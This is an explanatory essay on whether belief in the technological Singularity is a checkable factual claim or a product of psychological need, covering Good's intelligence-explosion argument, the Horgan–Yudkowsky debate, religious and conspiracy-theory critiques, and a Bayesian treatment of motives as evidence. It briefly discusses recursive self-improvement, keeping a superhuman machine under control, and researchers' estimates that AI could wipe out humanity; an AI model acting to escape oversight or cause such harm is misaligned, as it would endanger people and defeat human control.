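# Is the Singularity a question of fact that can be checked, or a belief shaped by psychological needs?

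## The claim and the origin of the dispute

The technological Singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply for ordinary forecasting. People have argued about it for decades, and much of the argument is about the people who believe in it. Critics say the idea appeals because it offers an escape from death, or the hope that something smarter than us will solve our problems. Defenders answer that a prediction's appeal has no bearing on whether it comes true.

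Both positions appear in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview for *Scientific American*. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had spent years warning about advanced AI. Horgan reminded Yudkowsky that he himself had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and asked why this view was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", and that this never works.

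"Singularity" has meant several things, so no one can judge who had the stronger case in that exchange without first knowing what they were arguing about.

### What the word has meant

The word came into the subject through mathematicians. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. By 2007 so many people were using the word in so many ways that Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong one. (He credited the word to the novelist Vernor Vinge, which overlooks Ulam.)

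One school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that technological change accelerates because each advance helps produce the next. The change people have seen in their own lifetimes is therefore a poor guide to how much is coming. The strong version of this claim adds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, regular enough to predict dates from. In 2005, Kurzweil used such curves to put the Singularity at around 2045.

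Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, instead had in mind a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He thought that once minds greater than ours exist, we can no more see what comes next than we can see into a black hole. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of this claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. But the example does not fully support the strong version, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win.

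The third sense is the intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Its central idea is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, that intelligence can produce better technology.

The modest versions of these claims support one another, but the bold versions conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Using it to describe 2099, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived, assumes that the curve still holds when something much faster than a human engineer is doing the engineering. An intelligence explosion would break the curve, and a true prediction horizon would make it impossible to predict what 2099 will be like. The claims also require different evidence. Computing could keep getting cheaper on Kurzweil's schedule without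 an intelligence explosion ever happening, and an explosion could come after twenty years of slow progress.

Yudkowsky also described, with some irritation, a fourth meaning that he thought people picked up from blog posts about newspaper articles. In this sense, the Singularity is a vague, huge event that a bunch of nerds await as a kind of religion.

By 2016 Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "Singularity". He told Horgan it had become a "suitcase word", with too many incompatible meanings packed into it. Horgan also put the question to Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, who answered with an invented creed called "robotruckism". She wrote that she would happily forecast driverless freight, but would hesitate to say she "believed in" robotruckism if the word also implied a whole set of economic and sociological doctrines. She confidently forecast an intelligence explosion but was less sure about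 the other ideas attached to the word "Singularity".

Ten years later, people still use "singularity" to mean different things. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune (2026) defined the word as AI that surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined it as AI that can improve itself. These claims differ because a system might improve itself while it is still worse than people at most things, or surpass people and then stop improving. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, replied that Altman was wrong, but nobody can judge who is right without first settling which claim is at issue. The rest of this report examines Good's claim.

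### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines would be better designers in turn. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge, who regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity, quotes this argument.

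Good's argument is nearly true by definition up to the word "unquestionably". The rest assumes, without showing, that each generation of machines can keep finding improvements as large as the last. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the series peters out, leaving a machine somewhat better than its makers but no explosion. Yudkowsky's 2007 version makes the requirement explicit by comparing the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must, on average, set off more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the intelligence explosion, is less certain that this would happen than Good, who named it. He told Horgan that the outcome could be a cascade or a "fizzle", depending on facts about algorithms that nobody yet knew.

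Good opens his paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he goes on to guess that man will build "the deus ex machina in his own image". A critic who suspects that hope of rescue lies behind the idea will find that hope in the first sentence. But the argument about machines designing machines does not depend on that sentence, so people can accept or reject it on the same grounds whether or not they think humanity needs ultraintelligent machines to survive.

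Good's definition also sets a very high bar. People now more often talk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The magazine Arc defines it as a computer system at least as good as any human at most economically valuable tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. A system could meet one of these definitions well before the other. For Good's argument, though, the ability that matters is skill at building AI, and a system might have enough of that to start the loop while still being very bad at other tasks, such as plumbing.

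This loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. Some people reserve the term for the fully automatic case. *When AI builds itself*, a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for instance, uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun even when they agree about everything happening in the laboratory. The broader meaning is more useful here, so this report uses it and adds "fully autonomous" where it means the stricter one.

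Neither meaning amounts to an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid and self-sustaining rise in AI capability caused by the loop. The loop can continue even if each pass returns a little less than the last. According to Fortune (2025), people in AI circles call the moment when AI begins to improve itself "takeoff", and they argue over whether it would be slow or fast.

### How Horgan and Yudkowsky came to argue

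In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the Singularity and asked Horgan to write about consciousness. In his essay he complained that engineers and scientists should be helping with the world's problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity". *Waiting for the Rapture*, the magazine's introduction to the issue, similarly describes singularitarians as people who forecast marvels within a period "so conveniently short" that they can hope to live forever themselves. It also acknowledges that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", which is an important concession because Good's argument is one of them.

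In June of that year Horgan and Yudkowsky talked on Bloggingheads.tv, a site that hosted video conversations. Horgan later wrote that it "didn't go well" and blamed himself for assuming that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake was understandable but large, since in the 2016 interview Yudkowsky rejected nearly everything that people associate with Kurzweil. He did not think that Moore's law could predict the arrival of AI, which he regarded as a software problem, and he did not expect humans and machines to merge. He thought good outcomes would take hard work and would not come by default. The only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he said that nobody knew whether it was near or far.

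Horgan debated Kurzweil himself in 2008 at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he was, by his own description, the token sceptic. His account of the debate in *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025) shows that he never relied on psychology alone. He told the audience that science had made little headway against cancer and schizophrenia and did not know how brains make minds. These are factual claims that anyone can check. They count against Kurzweil's picture of progress on every front, but less against Good's loop, which needs progress in only one field.

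Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, returned to the Bloggingheads conversation a couple of years later in *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*, a video discussion of the Singularity. Aaronson said that Horgan had voiced the reaction many people have on first hearing the idea, that it sounds like a "rapture of the nerds". Yudkowsky objected that it does not even sound like that. He said listeners recognise a familiar type of fantasy and add the immortality and the utopia themselves, even if nobody has mentioned them. Aaronson's own doubts were about timing. He could find nothing in the laws of physics to rule out machines building smarter machines, but he guessed that it would take a few thousand years, while Yudkowsky thought in terms of decades.

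Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson, because the problem felt very hard to him, had picked a length of time that sounded equally impressive rather than really estimating one. Aaronson agreed that this was basically correct. The suggestion sits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's later remark to Horgan that psychoanalysis never works.

By 2016 Horgan knew who Yudkowsky was and described him as no one's follower. But he still introduced him as an example of a smart person who believes something preposterous, alongside the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. In 2025 Horgan quoted his own sentence from 2008 and stood by it. He used to find the Singularity funny, but now that ChatGPT existed and some of the world's richest men were attached to some version of the idea, it scared him.

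### Why the question matters more in 2026

When Yudkowsky answered Horgan in 2016, he had to suppose an AI that could do the work of the people improving it. AI now routinely does some of that work. Anthropic reports that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though it adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that leading laboratories consider autonomous improvement near. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the testing organisation METR concluded in November that AI was a large part of the reason Anthropic's models were improving markedly faster. Researchers can now measure some of this progress, but most of the people who can observe it from inside work for companies that gain when investors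 believe in it. After Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, Fortune noted that some readers accused him of shameless hype. This new financial motive is very different from a fear of death, but it raises the same question of how far to trust people who believe in the Singularity.

### Three questions in one

Horgan's phrase contains three separate accusations. "Escapist" is about why people believe in the Singularity, "pseudoscientific" is about whether they have good grounds for believing in it, and "fantasy" means that it isn't true. Yudkowsky's reply is aimed at the argument that the belief is false because it is escapist. It is less clear whether Horgan meant to argue that, but the charge of pseudoscience would need an answer even if he did not.

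Why someone holds a belief, whether it is justified, and whether it is true are separate questions. Suppose a man has just bought a house beside a river and is sure that it will never flood. His confidence may come entirely from not wanting to have wasted his money. Whether it is justified depends on what he has done to check, such as reading the flood records, but whether the house floods depends on the river. It could stay dry for fifty years even if he has read nothing, or flood in the first winter even if he has studied every record. *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, a commentary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), makes the same point against Horgan, that a yearning may produce a belief without making it false.

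The man by the river may be guilty of motivated reasoning, which means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. People can do this without lying or even noticing it. He reads the reassuring survey twice and the alarming one quickly, and comes away feeling that he has looked into the matter. People can want even an unpleasant conclusion because their friends hold it, because they have defended it in print, or because it makes their work important. Sceptics also have conclusions they want to be true. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he was arguing against a sense of "eternal normality", the feeling that our brief civilisation must last.

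Motivated reasoning is a fault in how someone arrived at a belief, so it bears most directly on whether the belief is justified. Yudkowsky's remark to Aaronson worked this way. If Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years expressed a feeling of difficulty, then he had no good reason for the number, and Yudkowsky had no reason to move towards it. But the remark was not evidence that the true figure was shorter.

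## The case that the belief meets a psychological need

Critics who offer psychological explanations for belief in the Singularity disagree about what explains it. John Horgan attributes it to wishful thinking. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks believers adopted an old story about the end of the world. Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist, compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy theory. Evidence for one of these explanations does little to support the others, and some of them, even if correct, would not be a reason to think the belief false.

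### The wish to escape death

Horgan began his 2008 essay with his own ageing and admitted that he would love to believe the Singularity was near. He concluded, in a passage that IEET quotes, that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and "a kind of rapture for nerds". Some Protestant churches teach that in the rapture Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. People usually credit the phrase to the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who used it in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Horgan thought that religious and technological hopes of immortality both spring from a "yearning for transcendence".

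The argument has three premises: people do not want to die, the Singularity offers them a way not to, and people readily believe what they want to be true. It concludes that the wish to avoid death explains belief in the Singularity. The first premise is uncontroversial. The second holds for Kurzweil's version of the Singularity but not for Good's. The third is true of people in general, but we can't infer from it how much a wish contributes to any particular belief.

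Kurzweil is the best example for the argument. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), his father died of a heart attack at fifty-seven, and while mourning him Kurzweil began to think as an engineer about how to bring the dead back. He told *Rolling Stone* that he had "made an issue of overcoming death", and he traces his interest in future technology to that loss. *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan's 2010 column in *Scientific American*, cites a *New York Times* report that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect his father.

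Few people have documented their own motives as thoroughly as Kurzweil, but his story best explains why he took up the subject. A researcher who goes into oncology because her mother died of cancer also has a motive, but people don't doubt her results for that reason, provided she would have accepted disappointing ones. Critics would need to show that Kurzweil would have made the same forecast whatever the evidence, and they can't do that from his biography.

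Horgan's own case complicates his theory. Zimmer (2011), in *Brain Cuttings*, recalls a later Horgan essay, "Science Cult", in which Horgan acknowledged that part of him enjoys visions such as boosting his IQ to 1,000. He feels the attraction but doesn't believe, so the wish can't be enough to produce the belief, and something else must separate him from Kurzweil. Horgan would say that he looked at what is happening in science. Kurzweil's explanation is that doubters picture history as a straight line when it is really an exponential curve. Each thinks the other has misread the evidence, and neither can settle that disagreement by pointing to the other's hopes.

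In the 2010 column, Horgan also considered a financial motive. He wrote that Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008, but he now wondered whether Kurzweil kept up the act to sell books, lectures, courses and health supplements. This doesn't fit well with the claim that Kurzweil believes his forecast because he wants it to be true, since it implies that he no longer believes it. Kurzweil could have believed it at first and stopped later, as Horgan suggests, but Horgan gives no evidence that he did.

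Strictly, the argument from wishing is about what causes the belief. It supports calling the belief unjustified only if believers also lack good reasons unrelated to the wish. Horgan knew this and argued separately that they lack such reasons.

### Horgan's argument from the brain

The neural code is the set of rules by which the brain's signals carry perceptions, memories and thoughts. Nobody knows those rules, and Horgan regards finding them as the most consequential problem in science and by far the hardest. He also thinks each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible", so what distinguishes one person from another would be very difficult to extract from a brain and move elsewhere. On his view, even someone who solved the neural code might not be able to copy a person into a machine.

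Kurzweil argues, in a passage Horgan quotes in Scientific American, that the brain must be far simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, a level of complexity that engineers can handle. Horgan replied that researchers in neuroscience and genetics had spent a decade or two uncovering more and more complexity. Ten years after scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, few of the medical benefits they had promised had arrived.

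Horgan has the stronger argument here. The size of the genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Disappointing medical results are a fair reason to distrust Kurzweil's schedule, though they don't prove that nobody will ever decode the brain.

The neural code would be just as obscure if Kurzweil had been indifferent to death, so this part of Horgan's case does not depend on anyone's motives. It is also the part that bears on whether the prediction is true. But it is an argument against mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, which Good's loop does not require. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous old conjecture about prime numbers,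 while working with Claude. Engineers had built Claude without first working out the neural code. Horgan's argument still holds against uploading, but it has little force against an intelligence explosion.

### Geraci and the inherited story

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same elements in popular books about robotics and AI, especially those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the comparison at length, and the resemblance is more than superficial.

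| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make us slow to learn, quick to forget, and mortal |
| Coming break | God will soon defeat evil | Machine intelligence will soon overtake ours |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| Perfected world | God founds a new kingdom | Intelligence spreads through the universe and turns it into a vast computer |
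| The dead | God raises them | Simulations bring them back |
| Certainty | God has planned it | Evolution and the laws of progress guarantee it |

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that apocalyptic thinking about AI consistently treats mind, software and machine as good, and body, hardware and biology as bad. They also find that its events follow a similar order to those in Christian prophecy, where Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the planet's final destruction. In the AI version, technology creates an earthly paradise before machines eliminate biological life.

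Geraci makes the strong causal claim that beliefs in transcendent machines and uploaded minds "are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He doesn't infer that they are false. He says promises of such technology matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect how governments and companies spend money on robots. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) even considers how humanity should welcome AGI if it arises.

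Geraci also doubts the predictions themselves, but he argues for those doubts separately. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he points out that a machine that can answer your emails may only show how little we have come to expect from emails, and that such a machine is still far from a godlike one. He adds that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses. That counts against the truth of AI forecasts only if they belong in the same class as the Book of Revelation, and a shared plot isn't enough to put them there. Whether the two kinds of author arrived at their predictions in the same way matters more.

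Geraci's best evidence for the causal claim is Japan, which has advanced robotics but, he finds, no comparable set of books promising escape from the body. This suggests that advanced robotics alone isn't enough to produce dreams of uploading. Japan has a different set of ideas about robots. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured things, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood.

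This comparison supports the view that religion affects what people hope robots will do for them. But it covers only two cultures, which differ in much besides religion. It also concerns how people feel about robots and whether they long to leave their bodies, so it provides very little evidence about whether Japanese and American engineers would give different answers if asked whether AI could improve itself.

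Evidence about individual believers is thinner. In a survey Geraci ran, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, which doesn't show that they believed it. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He accepts that most Western robotics research does not depend on these claims.

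### Whether likeness shows a common cause

The charge that belief in the Singularity is religion in disguise assumes that two beliefs so similar must have the same source, but beliefs can be similar for other reasons.

One explanation for the religious language is that advocates borrow it deliberately. *In Algorithms We Trust* (Schradle, 2020) quotes Geraci's observation that advocates use religious categories "to heighten the allure of their subject matter". Kurzweil has called his work a spiritual quest and has said that we need a new religion. An author who reaches a conclusion about computers and then looks for stirring words will find them in the Bible, because that is where his readers get theirs. In that case, religion explains how he writes about his conclusion but not why he believes it.

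Religion and technology may also both answer wishes that are older than either. Hughes (2012), who headed the institute that published the commentary against Horgan, writes that people began imagining radically better lives as soon as they could think abstractly, and that they developed medicines. The wish to avoid illness led people to make many useless charms as well as penicillin, so knowing that a remedy began with that wish doesn't tell you whether it works.

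The features are also easy to find elsewhere. The campaign to eradicate smallpox had a corrupt present in which the disease killed and blinded people, a coming break, new bodies that the virus could not infect, and a world free of the disease forever. Its organisers set a target date. The campaign worked, and the last natural case was in 1977. Any plan to end a great evil by a great change will match the first few rows of the table. The later rows, on resurrection and guaranteed progress, are more distinctive, and they fit Moravec and Kurzweil much better than anyone else. Even within Geraci's group, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies. Good's argument about machines designing machines does not involve souls.

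Schradle reads many of the same authors and concludes that they are thinking magically. This conclusion draws on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's idea that magic treats human actions as part of the workings of nature. If the same books fit the templates for both apocalypse and magic, those templates may be loose enough to fit many other things.

The likeness makes a common cause fairly probable for some of Kurzweil's themes, but not for the self-improvement loop. Critics usually want a broader result, but this one still gives readers a reason to ask for separate evidence for each claim when a forecast combines uploading and the resurrection of the dead with an intelligence explosion.

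One believer, John Messerly, replies in his IEET commentary that Horgan discredits technological immortality by associating it with the religious kind. In his view technological immortality, unlike religious immortality, rests on scientific possibilities rather than yearning alone, as Horgan half admits when he says that cracking the neural code might make uploading real. Messerly concludes that the Singularity is science fiction for now but not pseudoscience.

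Messerly is right that a shared wish does not make the two equally credible. But "scientific possibility" is a low standard. Physics allows a city on Mars, but anyone who promised one by 2045 would still have to explain who would build it. Messerly ends by suggesting that cracking the neural code may solve most of our other problems, which is the hope of rescue that Horgan complained about.

Geraci reports that the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge thinks religion offers psychological compensation for things people cannot have, and that technology will drive religion out by providing those things. On this view, the critics are right that the belief meets a psychological need but wrong to treat this as an objection, because people can need things that really exist. However, the need is not evidence that the technology will arrive, so Bainbridge still has to argue for that separately.

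### The comparison with conspiracy theories

Heaven (2025) applies this criticism to AGI rather than the Singularity in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2025). He sees magical thinking, the pursuit of hidden truths and a desire for transcendence in the belief. He argues that it serves the companies that promote it, pulls money and talent away from tangible problems, distorts how people see the technology's real risks and makes people complacent about hard global problems.

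Conspiracy theorists, in the ordinary sense, believe that powerful people are secretly plotting something. Belief in AGI involves no such plot, so the comparison has to be about how people hold the belief, and the criticism is mainly that they justify it poorly. If believers explain away every disappointment, their confidence no longer depends on the evidence, and nobody else should treat that confidence as evidence. Heaven goes further when he treats AGI as a myth, because that is a claim about the world and would need support from what AI can and cannot do.

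The pursuit of hidden truths is a weaker sign of delusion in believers in the Singularity than in people who think the moon landing was faked, because AI companies do know things about their systems that outsiders don't. Outsiders can fairly complain that they have to take the companies' word for it. The point about commercial interest is sound, but it explains why companies spread the belief better than it explains why people accept it. It also doesn't show that the belief is false, just as a drug may work even if the chemist who says so is employed by the company that makes it.

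Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, also write that AGI always seems to be in the future, so AI can be viewed as a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world. This was a fair description when they wrote it, but it no longer is. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, recounts with some disgust that in September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA and Altman said the release of the model GPT-6 Astra meant the age of AGI had begun.

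An announcement by two men with something to sell doesn't settle the matter, because a declared arrival is useful evidence only if other people can check it. Monroe, who calls AGI a marketing term, counts the announcement as more marketing. The history of prophecy gives his view some support. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return in 1844. When that didn't happen, some of his followers decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it.

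People can check some of these claims. Whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms doesn't depend on whether the reader longs for transcendence. In October 2025, Heaven treated the expectation that AI would soon do intellectual work beyond the reach of the best people as magical thinking. That part of his article has dated, because a mathematician working with AI has since found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is work of that kind. His treatment of AGI as a myth has become a dispute about definitions, since a system can help prove a theorem that defeated everyone for over a century and still fall short of people at other tasks. The proof doesn't answer his complaints about where the money goes and who profits, which remain current.

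### People who expect extinction

Many people who believe in the Singularity expect AI to kill them, which would be odd if the belief came from a wish to escape death. In autumn 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

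Critics differ on which psychological need the belief meets. The best-known answer comes from the science writer Philip Ball. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the technology industry has cultivated, and come to believe, a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond ordinary comprehension. According to this myth, if AI is the product of their special genius, it must be terribly dangerous. On this account, the need is to feel important, and fear of AI meets it at least as well as hope does, because someone who may be about to end the world seems more important than someone who has made a useful chatbot.

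Geraci and Robinson summarise another answer, from the anthropologist Beth Singler, who argues that anxiety lies at the root of both the hope and the fear. Edge's *The Myth Of AI* contains a third, which explains the fear without assuming a hidden psychological need. On this account, a rich and influential subculture has long promoted the idea that computers will inevitably become smarter than us and take over. Some people welcome the prospect, and others hear them and are horrified. Their fear comes from believing what the hopeful told them, so it is mistaken if the hopeful are wrong.

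That third account is historically the most plausible of the three, because it explains why the two camps agree on so much about what AI will be able to do but disagree about whether to be pleased. But it leaves open whether the first group had good reasons for saying that machines would overtake us, and the second group's feelings can't help answer that.

It is easy to extend the comparison with religion to people who fear AI. The Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) presents Hinton as a modern-day prophet who speaks out because he feels "somewhat responsible". That feeling would explain why he gives interviews, but not why he thinks the danger is real. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* extends the comparison further, with a godlike machine in 2027, an automated messiah, eternal life in the cloud for the faithful, and a robot apocalypse for those left behind.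 This list combines the views of people who disagree with each other, since Yudkowsky, for example, does not expect the faithful to be all right.

Ball writes that the real counter-argument to the industry's warnings is about the framing, not the numbers or probabilities. He may well be right that broadcasters defer too much to people in the industry and too little to their critics. But a discussion of framing does not help a viewer judge whether Hubinger's 10 per cent should be 1 per cent or 50.

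### Whether the explanation could be wrong

According to the theory, people hope for the Singularity because they fear death, and they dread it because dread makes them feel important. The theory treats religious language, such as Kurzweil's, as a sign of open religion, and the avoidance of such language as a sign of hidden religion. Schradle compares the engineer Hugo de Garis, who thinks superintelligent machines will deserve worship, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who dismissed gods and souls as superstition, and finds that their views "are not really so different". The comparison may have some merit, but if worshipping the machine and scorning all worship are both signs of the same underlying pattern, it is hard to think of an attitude that would not be.

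Critics often say that no observation could count against the Singularity. Their own explanation, that the belief meets a psychological need, should be held to the same standard. It has trouble meeting that standard because "need" can include safety, status, meaning, company and money, and almost everyone has some of these at stake in almost everything they believe. The explanation would fit disbelief just as well, since a person can feel important by warning of the end of the world or by seeing through the warnings when others don't.

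A more careful critic could name one need in advance, measure it separately from the belief, and predict who will hold the belief. If the need is to escape death, the belief should be more common among people who fear death more, and less common among people who expect to go to heaven. A forecaster's belief should weaken when his estimated date for the Singularity moves past his own likely lifespan. Believers should also rarely expect AI to kill everyone.

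That last prediction has failed. The wish to escape death does not explain, in general, why people expect an intelligence explosion, although it is still a good explanation of why Kurzweil became interested. Critics who reply that the doomsayers must want meaning or importance instead may be right about some of them, but they have replaced a theory that made a risky prediction with one that has not yet made any. Testing the other predictions requires data on what forecasters want and what they forecast, which close reading of Kurzweil cannot supply.

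## The reply that motives cannot settle a factual question

If critics collected that data, they might find that the people who most fear death are also the most likely to expect an intelligence explosion. On Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, they would then have learned something about believers but almost nothing about whether the explosion will happen. He told John Horgan that forecasting facts by psychoanalysing people "never works", and gave an argument for this. According to *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016), a notice from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, the interview took place by email, so he had time to choose his words.

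### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky asked Horgan to imagine an AI that can do the same work as the people improving it, and that then sets about improving itself. Set out in order, his reasoning about what happens next runs like this:

1. Either the AI's improvements lead to further improvements in a rapid cascade that ends in superintelligence (intelligence far beyond ours), or they fizzle out.
2. Which of these happens depends on facts about algorithms and about what improvements are there to be found.
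3. Some people will be escapist whatever those facts are.
4. An observation is strong evidence only if it is much likelier in one case than in the other.
5. So finding escapists among the believers is not strong evidence about whether self-improvement will cascade or fizzle.

He compares trying to get solid information from people's motives to trying to run a car without fuel. Answering the question requires asking what would look different if AI self-improvement stalled.

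Yudkowsky illustrates this with goblins. He thinks the rational way to decide whether there are goblins in the closet is to go and look, which leads to belief if there are any and disbelief if there aren't. Many people suppose that it is rational to disbelieve because the belief is childish, outdated and held by stupid people. They would disbelieve even if the closet contained goblins, so they are right in our world only because there happen to be no goblins.

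The goblin example overstates the need to look. Most adults reasonably go to bed without checking the closet, because they have opened closets thousands of times without finding a goblin and the report comes from a four-year-old. Horgan could say he is reasoning the same way, since people have often predicted that the world was about to be transformed and have usually been wrong. That is a respectable argument, but its strength comes from the record of past predictions, and the childishness of the belief adds very little.

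A more serious difficulty is that nobody could check Yudkowsky's claim directly in 2016, because nobody had built the AI he was describing. He admitted this, but suggested that people could still get "sneak peeks" from indirect evidence in computer chess and human evolution.

### How far an escapist believer should move you

Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities using new evidence, lets us quantify "not strong". The new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the new observation. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the observation is not evidence for or against the claim.

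Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is as likely as not might learn that many of its believers are escapists. How much this should change their mind depends on how likely the claim would be to have many escapist believers if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Nobody has measured these two probabilities, so any figures are only illustrations. If both are 95%, their ratio is 1, and the belief stays at 50%. If the first is 90% and the second is 95%, the ratio is about 0.947, so even odds become 0.947 to 1, and the belief falls to about 48.6%. Someone who started at 10% would fall to about 9.5%.

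A critic who wants to lower confidence in the claim from 50% to 10% needs a much lower ratio, one-ninth. If the chance of finding escapist believers is 95% when the claim is false, it would have to be less than 11% when the claim is true. That is hard to accept, because a true forecast of rescue would attract people who long for rescue just as a false one would.

Small shifts can add up. If ten believers each supplied independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.947, the probability that the belief is true would drop from 50% to about 37%. But believers in the Singularity tend to read the same books and know one another, so a critic who has already found nine escapists among them learns much less from finding a tenth.

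Earlier in the interview, Yudkowsky applies the same rule to religious believers. Mormons are told that they will know the Book of Mormon is true by a burning sensation in the heart. He sets the odds against the book at a billion to one, then asks how likely people would be to feel the burning if the book were false but they had been told to expect it. That is fairly likely, so the feeling should barely change those odds. The critic's diagnosis of escapism is weak evidence for the same reason as the believer's feeling, because both would probably occur whether or not the belief was true.

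### The genetic fallacy

The argument is much older than the dispute about AI. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim true or false only by where the belief in it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, traces the term to the 1920s or 1930s, when it meant confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. Some logic textbooks now apply the term only to rejecting a belief because of its origin, while others also apply it to accepting one for that reason.

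Klement describes a politician who adopts a position on gun control because she learns from a study that she can't win otherwise. It would be a mistake to infer that the position is wrong. If she had adopted it knowing that it would cost her donations, people might admire her courage, but it would be equally mistaken to infer that she was right. Similarly, a researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn about extinction from AI has shown that she means it, but her warning still needs independent support.

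Klement also explains why a belief's bad origin rarely shows that the belief is false. A critic would have to show that it came from an "anti-reliable" process, meaning one that produces many more false beliefs than true ones. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable. Klement compares it to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. Learning that someone consulted the eight-ball may show that his belief is unjustified, but not that it is false.

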